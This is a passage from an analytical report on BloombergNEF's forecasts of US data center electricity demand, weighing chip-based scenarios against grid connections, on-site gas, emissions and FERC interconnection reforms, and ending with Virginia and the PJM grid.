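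The two global figures may not be directly comparable. The April 2025 figure came from BNEF's long-term energy outlook, which estimates how much data people will use and the energy needed to process, store and transfer it. The US forecast starts from announced projects instead, and the November global figure may be based more on that approach.

A BloombergNEF press release from May 2026 also suggests that the method changed. It puts global data center use at 1,114 TWh, or 3.6% of all electricity, in 2050. But it also puts data centers' share at a tenth of the world's electricity that year, so the 1,114 TWh figure is probably for 2035. If so, the long-term outlook barely changed in a year and the global figure then more than doubled in six months, which a change of method would explain more easily than new demand alone.

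As of early December 2026, BNEF's latest US forecast for 2035 was still 194 GW. The November report deals mainly with policies for connecting data centers to the grid. The three US forecasts appeared seven to eight months apart, and at that pace the next would come around March 2027.

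## The chip scenario: 207 GW by 2033

BloombergNEF included a chip scenario for the first time in July 2026. In that scenario, AI capacity in the United States reaches 207 GW by 2033, two years before total data center capacity reaches 194 GW in the base case.

### From chips to gigawatts

A chip-based forecast multiplies the number of chips in use by the power each one needs, then divides the total among countries. It starts from a chip's rated power, which is roughly the most the chip can draw continuously.

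For example, Nvidia rates each AI chip in its GB200 systems at up to 1,200 watts, so a million of them can draw 1.2 GW. The rest of the server, the network and the cooling bring the total to about 2.44 times that, or 2.93 GW. If owners retire 500,000 of Nvidia's older 700-watt H100 chips in the same year, that frees 0.85 GW by the same factor, and the net increase is 2.07 GW. If 64% of that increase is in the United States, US capacity grows by about 1.3 GW.

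Each step adds uncertainty. Chip companies rarely disclose how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database relies mainly on revenue, prices and analysts' estimates. The high end of most of its ranges is about twice the low end.

The assumed chip lifetime matters just as much. If sales are steady, the capacity in use equals annual sales multiplied by the years each chip stays in service. Epoch AI puts a typical lifespan at three to six years, so two analysts with the same sales forecast could produce capacity estimates that differ by a factor of two.

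BNEF takes its sales figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, whose outlook only Bloomberg Terminal subscribers can read. BNEF has not published the power per chip or the lifetime it assumes.

### The gap to the base case

If chip sales were the only limit, companies would add as much as 325 GW worldwide between 2023 and 2033, including 207 GW (64%) in the United States, according to BloombergNEF. The scenario exceeds the base case by 42 GW in 2030 and 63 GW in 2033, Utility Dive reported. The two missing figures in the table were calculated by adding or subtracting these gaps.

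| | 2030 | 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip scenario | 160 GW (calculated) | 207 GW |
| Base case | 118 GW | 144 GW (calculated) |
| Gap | 42 GW | 63 GW |

The 144 GW figure for 2033 is below a smooth path from 118 GW in 2030 to 194 GW in 2035, which would reach about 160 GW in 2033. If 144 GW is right, developers would add about 9 GW a year from 2031 to 2033 and then 25 GW a year in 2034 and 2035.

One explanation is that BNEF compares only capacity additions. It describes the 325 GW as capacity "added globally between 2023-2033", so the 144 GW may leave out 15 to 20 GW of US data centers that already existed. In that case, the chip scenario for 2030 may be nearer 140 GW than 160 GW. The other explanation is a real surge in capacity late in the forecast. Developers other than hyperscalers take 8.4 years on average to open a project after announcing it, so projects they announced in early 2026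 would open in the second half of 2034. BNEF's public figures fit either explanation.

### Added capacity and total demand

Utility Dive described the scenario as 207 GW of "U.S. data center demand by 2033", which sounds like a total for all data centers. The description is nearly right as a total for AI alone, because including the AI data centers already running in 2023 would barely change the result. They needed only 4.3 GW worldwide that year, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology.

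The 207 GW scenario covers only AI servers, so it is far too low as a total for all data centers. The base case also includes the data centers that run websites, company software and other ordinary computing. BloombergNEF acknowledges that the real shortfall is therefore larger than 63 GW, but does not estimate it.

BNEF expects AI to use a little over half of US data center capacity, so about 70 GW of the base case's 144 GW would serve other purposes. Adding that to the chip scenario's 207 GW gives a rough total of 277 GW. This is about 133 GW above the base case, or about twice the published gap.

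That estimate is probably too high, because BNEF seems to count some AI chips under other categories. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold worldwide through 2025 would need about 30 GW, including cooling and other overhead. If 64% of them were in the United States, those would need about 19 GW. BNEF's December 2025 forecast put AI at roughly 12% of US data center capacity, or about 6 GW. Some chips were still awaiting installation, but many probably run in colocation buildings or general cloud data centers. The true gap is likely between 63 and 133 GW.

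### Four ways the gap could close

Companies cannot run chips without data centers, so the two scenarios cannot both come true. BloombergNEF lists four changes that could reconcile them.

Owners could replace chips sooner. A replacement chip uses an existing power supply, so chip sales can grow faster than capacity. To close the gap this way, owners would have to retire an extra 63 GW of chips by 2033, more than three times the estimated 19 GW in the United States at the end of 2025. Earlier replacement could help, but it is unlikely to be enough alone.

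More of the chips could go abroad. If the US share of the 325 GW were 44% instead of 64%, the US total would fall to 144 GW. A 44% share would be close to the country's share of all data centers. London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) cites 2024 estimates of 42 GW in the United States and about 55 GW elsewhere, which puts the US share at 43%.

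AI chips are more concentrated, however. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, although some of it is in other countries. US customers' share of Nvidia's revenue rose from 31% to 47% in the two years to January 2025. BNEF's 64% is therefore plausible, but it assumes the United States will keep a much larger share of AI computing than it has of other computing.

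Companies could also buy fewer chips. At a 64% US share, worldwide additions would have to be 30% lower, at about 226 GW. Forecasts of chip sales differ by much more than that. In January 2026, TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026) forecast that the market for AI processors would grow from $220 billion in 2025 to more than $800 billion in 2030. In August 2025, another research firm, Omdia, had forecast $286 billion for 2030, according to TechIntelPro (2025). Omdia (2025) expected smaller, specialized models and more efficient software to slow demand.

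These sales forecasts can be converted roughly into power. Epoch AI estimates that a GB200 chip costs $33,000 to $42,000. At the midpoint, $1 billion buys about 27,000 chips, which need 78 MW including overhead. The table assumes steady growth between 2025 and 2030, adds the 30 GW of chips sold by the end of 2025, and does not subtract retired chips.

| Sales forecast | Spending, 2026–2030 | AI capacity worldwide in 2030 | US capacity at a 64% share |
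|---|---|---|---|
| TechInsights | $2.5 trillion | about 230 GW | about 147 GW |
| Omdia | $1.3 trillion | about 128 GW | about 82 GW |

The higher result is close to BNEF's chip scenario for 2030, so Bloomberg Intelligence probably expects sales similar to those in the TechInsights forecast. Omdia's forecast would eliminate the published gap, but it already looks too low. Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025. That is equivalent to $240 billion a year, and Omdia's figure for 2030 is less than 20% higher.

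The last possibility is that companies build data centers and power supplies at "unprecedented rates", in BloombergNEF's words. They would have to add about 8 GW a year on top of the base case's roughly 14 GW, for an extra 63 GW over the eight years from 2026 to 2033. BNEF doubts that the credible on-site gas projects developers have announced would be enough unless the grid also connects data centers much faster.

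Only faster construction would raise the base case. The other changes would lower the chip scenario, and small ones together could be enough. If companies bought 20% fewer chips and installed 55% of them in the United States, the US total would be 143 GW.

### Whether chips or power will run short

According to Axios' *The wild west of estimating data center power demand* (2026), BNEF thinks power and the difficulty of finding sites, not chip supply, are holding back AI's growth.

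The scenario alone cannot establish this, because BNEF takes the sales outlook as given. If projected chip sales exceed the projected space to install the chips, one of the two forecasts must be wrong, and it could be the sales forecast. Buyers have a strong reason not to stockpile chips. Computing performance per dollar has risen by about 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. A company that expects to wait a year for power can get about 50% more computing for its money by waiting to buy.

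The chip scenario needs independent evidence on how many chips manufacturers can make. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which did not yet appear in the company's sales.

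Electrical power grows more slowly than computing power because newer chips do more computing per watt. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing power at a single AI data center has doubled every seven months, and the record for electrical power has doubled every ten. That implies about 43% more computing per watt each year. If the same is true of all chips sold, the electrical power needed for each year's new chips has been growing by about 75% a year.

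At that growth rate, chips sold in 2025 would account for about 13 GW of the 30 GW total. Sales, measured in watts, would have to grow by only about 23% a year for the total to reach 325 GW by the end of 2033. If sales kept growing by 75% a year, the total would pass 325 GW during 2030. These figures don't account for retired chips, but they suggest that BNEF's scenario already assumes a sharp slowdown in the growth of chip sales.

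Other projections also suggest rapid growth. The research organization RAND projected up to 327 GW worldwide by 2030 by extending the exponential trend in chip supply, as the ITU report notes. That is almost the same total as BNEF's, but three years earlier. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, expects its revenue from them to grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage a year from 2024 to 2029, according to its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Higher prices could account for part of that growth, but probably not most of it.

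*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), an Epoch overview, projects 100 GW for US AI data centers by the end of the decade if the trend continues. That is well below the chip scenario's 140 to 160 GW for 2030, but far above the roughly 60 GW of AI capacity in the base case.

The best evidence against BNEF's view comes from the chip industry. According to Stratechery, a technology newsletter, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in January 2026 that cloud companies had told him they began arranging power five or six years earlier and that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". On a later call, Wei said a new factory takes two to three years to build and supply would stay very tight, according to t.media. Advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit, also constrained supply.

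Wei was relaying comments from customers that are the largest cloud companies, which plan far ahead. Most of BNEF's forecast growth comes from other developers, many of them new to the business and still looking for power. The limiting factor could therefore be chips for the large cloud companies and power for the other developers.

The chip shortage is also likely to ease sooner. TSMC planned to invest $52–56 billion in 2026, up from $40.9 billion in 2025, and a factory started that year could produce chips by 2029. BNEF's conclusion is therefore stronger for the early 2030s, when its gap is largest, than for the next two or three years.

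### The argument that there are too few chips

In July 2025, London Economics International used chip supply to argue that US forecasts were too high. The consultancy wrote its study for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group concerned that customers would pay for unneeded power plants and pipelines.

London Economics International added up forecasts from grid operators, utilities and other planners covering 77% of the US power sector, using the lowest forecast where there was a range. Together, the forecasts implied 57 GW of data center growth from 2025 to 2030. The consultancy then estimated that each AI chip, including overhead, would need just over 1,500 watts in 2025 and 1,750 watts in 2030. At those rates, US data centers would need an average of 5.8 million new chips a year.

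To estimate supply, the consultancy started with the 3.85 million data center chips that manufacturers shipped in 2023 and assumed average growth of 10.7% a year, to 7.9 million in 2030. Those chips could support only 63 GW of new data centers worldwide. To meet the forecasts, the United States would need 90% of the chips, although it accounted for less than half of world demand. The consultancy therefore concluded that the forecasts were not credible.

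The logic is sound, but the supply estimate was much too low. The growth rates came mostly from forecasts for the whole semiconductor industry, which also makes chips for phones, cars and appliances. The assumed power per chip was also low. It matches what the calculation would give for Nvidia's 700-watt H100 with a 3% increase each year. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, which includes the GB200, needed far more power.

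The power needed by chips actually sold soon exceeded the consultancy's estimate. Its assumptions imply about 5.1 million chips in 2025, which would need 7.7 GW worldwide. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia disclosed shipping three million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. At the GB200's rating of 1,200 watts, multiplied by 2.44 for overhead, those chips need about 8.8 GW. A few of them shipped in late 2024, but the total leaves out Nvidia's older chips and all chips from Google, Amazon and AMD.

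The consultancy's starting count seems too high for the most powerful chips. Nvidia shipped only four million Hopper chips, including the H100, outside China in about three years. The 2023 figure probably included many smaller chips. But the low power per chip and the slow growth rate outweighed that error.

Updated supply figures weaken the argument considerably. With about 13 GW of chips in 2025 and growth as TechInsights forecasts, world supply from 2025 to 2030 would be about 212 GW, and the US share of 57 GW would be 27%. With Omdia's much lower forecast, supply would be about 111 GW and the US share would be 51%, still below the 64% that BNEF expects.

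The same test applies to BNEF's base case, in which developers add 71 GW in the United States from 2026 to 2030. If all of it were for AI, it would take 36% of world chip supply under the TechInsights forecast and 72% under Omdia's. Since much of the new capacity is for other computing, the real shares would be lower. Chip supply is therefore a weak reason to doubt the base case, unless sales nearly stop growing.

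## Can the grid and on-site gas supply 194 GW?

In BloombergNEF's base case, developers add 147 GW of data centers between the end of 2025 and 2035. If the grid connected data centers at its record pace in each of those ten years, it could supply about two thirds of the new capacity. On-site gas would have to supply the rest, and developers have started building only a small part of that gas capacity.

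### Why grid connections take years

Studying and connecting a large data center takes years, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. Tom's Hardware reported waits of up to five years for high-power transformers. Utilities also postpone promised power, often without paying any penalty, according to the SemiAnalysis study *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), which gives the example of 500 MW promised for 2027 and later moved to 2029.

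The grid also needs enough power plants to serve the new customers, and those plants face long waits to connect. Osmonbekov's *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (2026) reports that US power projects that opened in 2025 had requested a connection a median of five years earlier. Bank of America estimates that the country could need more than 230 GW of new generating capacity over five years and that regulated utilities will add only about 93 GW, according to Utility Dive's *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW* (2026). Independent power companies will fill part of that gap.

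Grid planners credit a power plant with the output they can rely on when supply is tight, known as accredited capacity, rather than its full rated output. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast that the United States will add barely 15 GW of accredited capacity a year, rising to more than 20 GW a year by the end of the decade. Rob Gramlich, president of Grid Strategies, told Fortune that data centers account for about half of the growth in electricity demand.

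If data centers received half of the new accredited capacity, the grid could supply roughly 7.5 to 10 GW of new data centers a year. This estimate is crude because planners must hold some capacity in reserve, which lowers the figure, and data centers usually peak below their full capacity, which raises it. But it suggests that connecting data centers to the grid much faster than before would be difficult.

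### The 48 GW and 19 GW figures

BNEF estimates that the most new data center demand the US grid has ever connected in one year is 10 GW. If that rate doesn't increase, BloombergNEF calculates, developers will need 48 GW of on-site gas by 2035 to meet the base case. The public figures give almost the same result:

on-site gas needed = growth in capacity − (years × grid connections per year)

147 GW − (10 × 10 GW) = 47 GW

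The remaining difference is probably rounding, since a record of 9.9 GW would give 48 GW.

Press accounts of the same report give different numbers. According to Tom's Hardware, the record is 7.1 GW, and repeating it every year would leave a 19 GW shortfall even with on-site gas. Krawczyk's *Data center demand is soaring, and off-grid gas won’t fix the problem* also gives a record of about 7 GW and a 19 GW shortfall. Ten years at 7.1 GW would add 71 GW, leaving 76 GW still needed. A 19 GW shortfall would imply that BNEF expects about 57 GW of on-site gas.

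The 57 GW is a reconstruction. BNEF has not publicly explained the shortfall or why the two records differ.

The 10 GW and 7.1 GW figures could be the same record in different units, because 10 GW of data centers running at 71% of capacity would draw 7.1 GW on average. *Clean Energy Is Poised to Set New Records in the US* (Kaufman, Wade and colleagues, 2026) reports that BNEF expects data centers' average demand to reach 120 GW by 2035, about five times the current level. That is 62% of 194 GW, within the 54–64% range calculated earlier. Average demand would grow by about 96 GW, of which the grid would supply 71 GW. With a 19 GW shortfall, on-site gas would supply only about 6 GW, roughly what the plants under construction in July could provide.

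However, Tom's Hardware describes the 7.1 GW as capacity, which favors the 57 GW reading. BNEF's own summary is more direct, so the 48 GW figure is safer to use.

The connection rate matters more than the choice between the two accounts. For each additional GW that the grid connects per year, data centers need 10 GW less on-site gas by 2035. The table shows the formula's results for four rates.

| Grid connections per year | On-site gas needed by 2030 | On-site gas needed by 2035 |
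|---|---|---|
| 7.1 GW | 36 GW | 76 GW |
| 10 GW | 21 GW | 47 GW |
| 12.9 GW | 7 GW | 18 GW |
| 14.7 GW | none | none |

The 12.9 GW rate comes from 451 Research's figure of 64.4 GW for 2025, up 25% from a year earlier, according to S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026). That total includes cryptocurrency mines, so it is not directly comparable with BNEF's, but it suggests that the grid may already be connecting data centers faster than BNEF's record implies.

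The same method shows why BNEF doubts its chip scenario is achievable. If the grid connected 10 GW a year, the base case would need about 17 GW of on-site gas by 2033. The chip scenario is 63 GW higher, so it would need about 80 GW, more than all the on-site gas capacity that had a target date as of July.

### Why developers build their own plants

On-site gas usually costs more than a grid connection, but it can start sooner, and developers control the schedule. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found that developers typically request on-site power for 2027 or 2028, while grid connections often slip toward 2030.

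Rhodium Group's *Assessing Data Center Power Options with the Transition Acceleration Framework* (2026) points out that a delay is expensive because the chips are worth far more than the power equipment. At the prices and power needs in the previous section, one GW of capacity holds about $13 billion of AI chips. If the chips last three to six years, leaving them idle for one year wastes roughly $2 billion to $4 billion. SemiAnalysis estimates that a full set of backup generators for the same data center would cost about $1 billion.

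Some customers have also made on-site power cheaper by accepting more interruptions. Operators traditionally designed data centers to run 99.999% of the time, which requires a lot of spare equipment without the grid as backup. Meta now targets 99% for many of its AI data centers, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, which allows about 88 hours of downtime a year.

Most developers still want a grid connection eventually. BNEF expects most data centers to have one, and Latitude Media reported in July that Colossus 2 in Memphis was the only fully off-grid data center. On-site gas is therefore often a temporary supply, and a plant that starts as a data center's only source may later become its backup. A few developers plan to stay off the grid permanently, including Meta, which designed a campus in Ohio that will never connect to PJM.

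### How much on-site gas developers will build

By July, developers had announced 124 GW of on-site gas, more than twice the 48 GW that BNEF says its base case needs. But BNEF could find a target date for only 56% of it, or about 69 GW. Another 50 GW is speculative and has no timeline. *US Data Center Power Demand Could Reach 194GW by 2035* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that developers had more than 7.5 GW under construction and over 60 GW in preconstruction, which together come to about the same amount as the projects with target dates.

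To supply 48 GW, developers would have to complete about 70% of the dated capacity, or 39% of everything announced. If BNEF expects 57 GW, they would have to complete 82% of the dated capacity. Even 70% would be a high rate for plants that are mostly still only planned, though developers have nine years and can announce more projects.

They have already announced many more. By November, BNEF's count had risen to 165 GW in the United States and 181 GW worldwide, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026). The base case would need only 29% of the new US total. BNEF presents the count as a measure of potential scale, not a forecast.

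Construction progress is more informative than announcements. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counted about 90 GW of announced on-site power in June and more than 100 GW in October. Over those months, operating capacity nearly doubled and capacity under construction roughly quadrupled (Thomas 2026, *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*). Both started from a small base, but developers are clearly moving beyond announcements.

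Equipment is the main obstacle before 2030. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the wait for a gas turbine at three to four years, up from about 18 months. A turbine ordered in early 2027 would arrive in 2030 or 2031. If the grid connects 10 GW a year, the base case needs about 21 GW of on-site gas by 2030. Much of that capacity would have to come from turbines already on order or from equipment that is quicker to obtain.

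Many buyers ordered early. They ordered 51 GW of turbines in 2025, the most since 2000, and another 18 GW in the first quarter of 2026, according to S&P Global's *Data center loads drive gas turbine orders to highest level since 2000* (2026). Utilities need many of these turbines for ordinary power plants. S&P Global expects about 80 GW of new gas capacity through 2030, and BNEF expects 67.8 GW. Neither public account gives the on-site share.

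Developers can also avoid the longest waits by using reciprocating engines, which work like large truck engines, or fuel cells, which produce electricity from gas without burning it. In Cleanview's data, simple turbines account for about 46% of planned capacity, engines for 34% and fuel cells for 14% (Hausfather, 2026, *Off-grid data centers have 60-80% higher emissions*). These shares are uncertain because only about 30% of planned capacity has identified equipment. If that 30% also holds for Cleanview's June total, about 27 GW has identified equipment, slightly more than the 21 GW needed by 2030.

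Analysts disagree about how serious the shortage is. SemiAnalysis argues that newer suppliers have made the shortage far easier to overcome than many feared, and expects on-site power to supply well over half of new US data centers from 2028. Jigar Shah, a clean energy executive, has warned that turbines and the workers to maintain them are scarce. Tim Hade of the energy company Voltus told Latitude Media that few people have the electrical skills to run a large data center without the grid.

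Early results support some of that caution. BNEF notes that two data centers with on-site gas, Stargate in Abilene and Colossus 1 in Memphis, reported performance problems after starting up, and it concludes that some capacity may take longer to reach full output. On-site plants also need spare units to cover repairs and breakdowns. If plants can reliably deliver only 80% of their rated output, supplying 48 GW takes 60 GW of equipment.

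On-site gas capacity of 48 GW by 2035 seems plausible. Reaching 21 GW by 2030 is harder because developers have little time to order equipment they have not already secured.

### Emissions from on-site gas

Bloomberg Philanthropies, Michael Bloomberg's charity, commissioned BloombergNEF's November 2026 study of grid policy. In it, BloombergNEF estimates that on-site gas plants at US data centers would emit 345 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year if developers built every announced project. For comparison, electricity for the 400 largest US data centers caused about 28.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in a year, according to PBS News' *400 largest U.S. data centers produced more carbon dioxide in a year* (2026).

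The study also estimates that the plants would add emissions equal to 10% of the US power sector's 2025 total. This seems at first to conflict with the figure of 345 million tonnes, because US power plants emit roughly 1.4 to 1.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and 10% of that is about 145 million tonnes, less than half as much.

The likely explanation is that 345 million tonnes is the on-site plants' total emissions and 10%, or 145 million tonnes, is the net increase over supplying the data centers from the grid. Grid electricity would then emit about 200 million tonnes, so the on-site plants would emit about 70% more for the same power.

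Hausfather's independent estimates fit this explanation. On-site engines and simple turbines emit 63–80% more than average grid power when methane leaks are included, and 31–63% more when only carbon dioxide is counted. They burn more fuel per unit of electricity than large modern gas plants, and engines also release some unburned methane. The explanation is still an inference, because the study's public summary doesn't show how the two figures relate.

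The 345 million tonnes also implies that the plants would run well below full output. At Hausfather's rates of 705 to 740 kilograms per megawatt-hour, they would emit that much by generating about 470–490 TWh, a third of what 165 GW could generate in a year. BNEF may assume that developers will keep many units as spares or switch to the grid when they can.

Total emissions depend heavily on this assumption. Olya Irzak of the company Frost Methane estimates that 50 GW of on-site gas would emit 380 million tonnes over 18 months, including methane leaks. Per gigawatt, that is more than twice BNEF's figure.

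Developers are unlikely to build all 165 GW, so the 48 GW in the base case is a more realistic basis for estimating emissions. Scaling BNEF's estimate down to that capacity gives about 100 million tonnes a year. If the plants ran enough to supply data centers at 62% utilization, they would emit closer to 190 million tonnes. If the same ratio to grid power holds, the net increase would be roughly 3–5% of the power sector's emissions.

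The longer-term risk is that temporary gas plants become permanent. Once a developer has paid for a plant, running it may be cheaper than switching to the grid when a connection becomes available. Musfika Mishi, a BNEF associate, called this "fossil fuel lock-in." Grid emissions should fall as more clean power plants open, but the gas plants at off-grid data centers would keep running even when cheap solar or wind power is available elsewhere.

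### Rules meant to speed up connections

BloombergNEF's November study reviewed connection policies in 17 markets and found that most are too new to evaluate. Some are meant to remove weak applications from the queue, and others to process serious ones faster.

Financial commitments, such as application fees, deposits and minimum bills, have the best evidence behind them. They make it expensive to reserve power for a data center that may never open. AEP Ohio's queue fell from more than 30 GW to 13 GW after it adopted a tariff of this kind.

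The drop doesn't show that the remaining data centers will connect sooner, because a shorter queue saves time on studies but doesn't shorten the wait for transformers or new power plants.

Other utilities and governments require developers to meet basic criteria before they apply to connect. BNEF found this easy to implement but saw little evidence that stricter criteria speed up connections. Some also let data centers connect sooner if they bring new power plants to the grid. In the United States, many regions allow those plants to burn gas, so this policy can speed up connections without reducing emissions.

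The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission and wholesale electricity markets, while states regulate local utilities. FERC reformed the process for connecting power plants in 2023, but not the process for connecting large customers, according to IFP's *Fast and Secure Grid Interconnection for American AI Leadership* (2026). In 2025 the Department of Energy directed FERC to issue a final rule on large loads by April 30, 2026, according to Orrick's *FERC Grapples With Surging Reliability and Interconnection Demands From Data Centers* (2025).

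On June 18, 2026, FERC instead ordered six regional grid operators to justify their existing rules or propose new ones. According to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026), this fell short of what the Trump administration wanted. In its order to PJM, FERC (2026) suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer with a peak of at least 50 MW at one site. The orders also cover who pays for transmission, how data centers can share a site with power plants, and new services for customers that can reduce their use.

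FERC commissioner David LaCerte warned that the agency would write the rules itself if the operators failed to act (Howland 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*). But FERC's authority has limits. On October 9, it rejected most of a PJM plan to cut power to large customers that had not arranged matching new generation, finding that the plan intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

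The grid operators filed their new proposals on November 16. Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, reports that PJM proposed to study large customers and power plants together in a single one-year review. Interested parties have until about mid-December to comment, based on the timetable described by RMI, an energy research organization. The orders don't bind utilities outside the six regions, and most of Texas follows state rules.

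As of early December 2026, FERC had set no national deadline for connecting a data center. Even if it approves the proposals soon, a one-year study would shorten only the first part of the process. The new rules are more likely to affect connections in the 2030s than BNEF's forecast for 2030.

### Flexible connections

Flexible grid connections could help sooner. Planners have traditionally assumed that a customer might draw its full power at any time, including the few hours a year when the grid is most strained. A data center with a flexible connection agrees to cut its use in those hours, so the utility can connect it before all the upgrades are complete.

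Suppose that a 500 MW data center runs at full power all year, but the grid can supply only 350 MW during the 100 busiest hours. With a conventional connection, the data center would have to wait for grid upgrades. With a flexible one, it would cut its demand by 150 MW during those hours, a total of 15 gigawatt-hours, or about 0.3% of its annual use.

To reduce its use of the grid, the data center could postpone some computing, move it to another site, discharge batteries or start its own generators. On-site gas and flexible connections can work together because the gas plant lets the data center keep running when it draws less power from the grid.

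Few grid operators have made much use of this approach, according to CSIS's *Large Load Reform*. FERC has approved an interruptible service for large customers in the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, and PJM is developing its own. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think flexibility could make room for tens of gigawatts, but they expect commercial and regulatory barriers to slow its adoption.

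If flexible connections made room for another 20 GW by 2035, the base case would need 28 GW of on-site gas instead of 48 GW. New power plants would still be necessary, because the data centers would use large amounts of electricity during the rest of the year.

### Renewables and storage

Much of that electricity could come from renewables on the grid. BloombergNEF's *US Clean Power Rises With Data Centers* (2026), published in November, forecasts record clean power additions as data center demand and tax credits support solar, wind and storage. It also forecasts that gas will compete to supply the new demand. According to Kaufman and colleagues, BNEF expects 89 GW of clean energy additions in 2026 and more in 2027. Part of this growth comes from a rush to claim federal tax credits before they expire, so the pace may not last.

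These additions are much larger than the 14 or 15 GW of data centers that developers would add each year, but solar farms typically average about 25% of their maximum output over a year. At 62% utilization, each GW of data centers would need about 2.5 GW of solar to match its annual electricity use, and the solar farms would produce nothing at night.

Batteries can move some of that power to the evening. BNEF raised its forecast for US energy storage by 30% in October, and hyperscalers' interest in storage at or near their data centers has turned into firm orders (Martucci, 2026, *BNEF ups US energy storage deployment forecast by 30%*). But a four-hour battery can't cover a shortage that lasts all night. As companies add more of these batteries, the remaining risk shifts to longer shortages, so each new battery contributes less accredited capacity.

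Renewables have also played an extremely limited role in on-site power, which BNEF attributes to their land needs and variable output. They are therefore more likely to reduce how much gas power plants burn than to replace the 48 GW of on-site gas. Replacing much of that capacity would require connecting data centers to the grid faster.

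## Virginia and the PJM grid

BloombergNEF's public regional figures are for electric grids, not states. It forecasts that data centers will use 34% of the electricity on the PJM grid and 22% on ERCOT's grid in Texas by 2035, according to Tom's Hardware, which credits TechCrunch for the figures. PJM had about 16 GW of data centers at the end of 2025, more than any other US region, Utility Dive reported. That was 34% of the national total of 47 GW.

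BNEF has not said publicly how much data center capacity it expects PJM to have in 2035, but a rough estimate is about 68 GW. PJM's customers use roughly 800 TWh a year. At 60% utilization, 16 GW of data centers use about 84 TWh of that, or a little over 10%. If other customers' use stays flat, data centers would have to use about 370 TWh to reach a 34% share, which would take about 68 GW at 62% utilization. That would be 35% of BNEF's 194 GW, almost the same proportion as now.

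PJM forecasts that data center demand on its grid could grow by 70 GW by 2038, according to Howland's *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (2026). That is nearly 6 GW a year, similar to the estimate above of about 5 GW a year, although PJM forecasts peak demand and BNEF forecasts capacity.

### Virginia's data centers

Virginia is one of PJM's 13 states and has more data centers than any other state. 451 Research forecasts that Virginia's data centers will need 16.6 GW from the grid in 2026, up 27.7% from about 13 GW in 2025, according to S&P Global.

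451 Research uses a wider count than BNEF, so its 13 GW for Virginia can't be subtracted from BNEF's 16 GW for all of PJM. Scaling the Virginia figure down by the ratio of the two national totals (47 GW for BNEF, 64.4 GW for 451 Research) gives about 9.5 GW, or roughly 60% of PJM's data center capacity.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit funded largely by the power industry, estimates that data centers already use around 25% of Virginia's electricity, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of its work. *Powering Intelligence*, EPRI's 2026 update, projects a share of 39% to 57% by 2030, depending mainly on how many planned projects open. Even the low end is above the 34% that BNEF expects for PJM in 2035, because most PJM states have far fewer data centers than Virginia.

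Most of this demand falls on Dominion Energy, whose service area has more data centers than any other utility's in the world, according to Saha and Kearney (2026), in *Top US data center-serving utility Dominion tops profit estimates*. On October 15, 2026, Dominion filed a long-range plan that includes nearly 9 GW of new gas plants, more than its whole gas fleet in Virginia today, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Dominion Talks Batteries, Plans 9 GW of Gas; Merger Nears Showdown* (2026). 451 Research estimates that the state's data centers will add 3.6 GW of demand in 2026. At that pace, 9 GW would cover about two and a half years of growth.

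Demand would keep rising for some time even if developers stopped opening data centers, because many that are already running have not reached full load.

### Why data centers gathered in northern Virginia

Northern Virginia was an internet hub before it became known for data centers. MAE-East, one of the first points where commercial networks exchanged traffic, opened there in 1992, and the internet provider AOL later moved its headquarters to Loudoun County. Network companies built dense fiber-optic networks around both sites. A data center close to that fiber could reach many networks quickly and cheaply.

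The area also had open land, fairly cheap power and a large customer nearby, the federal government. Virginia later exempted much data center equipment from sales tax. Existing data centers then attracted more, because cloud companies like to put several within a few miles of each other so that one can take over from another with almost no delay.

In December 2025, BNEF found that the northern Virginia market was close to saturation and that new projects were moving to the center and south of the state, according to APPA. AI makes this move easier because training a model involves heavy data traffic between chips on the same campus but little with the outside world, so a training site can be far from the main internet exchanges. Blanford and colleagues see a similar shift toward states that have few data centers now, including Ohio, Indiana and Louisiana, and think developers of large training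 sites are prioritizing power and land.

Building data centers farther south in Virginia can solve a shortage of land or a bottleneck on a local power line. It does much less to relieve the regional shortage of power plants, because most of central and southern Virginia is also on the PJM grid.

### How the capacity auction works

PJM holds capacity auctions to make sure that enough power plants exist, since it does not build any itself. Through each auction, it pays plant owners to be available during a future delivery year, which starts on June 1. This payment is in addition to what owners earn for the electricity they generate.

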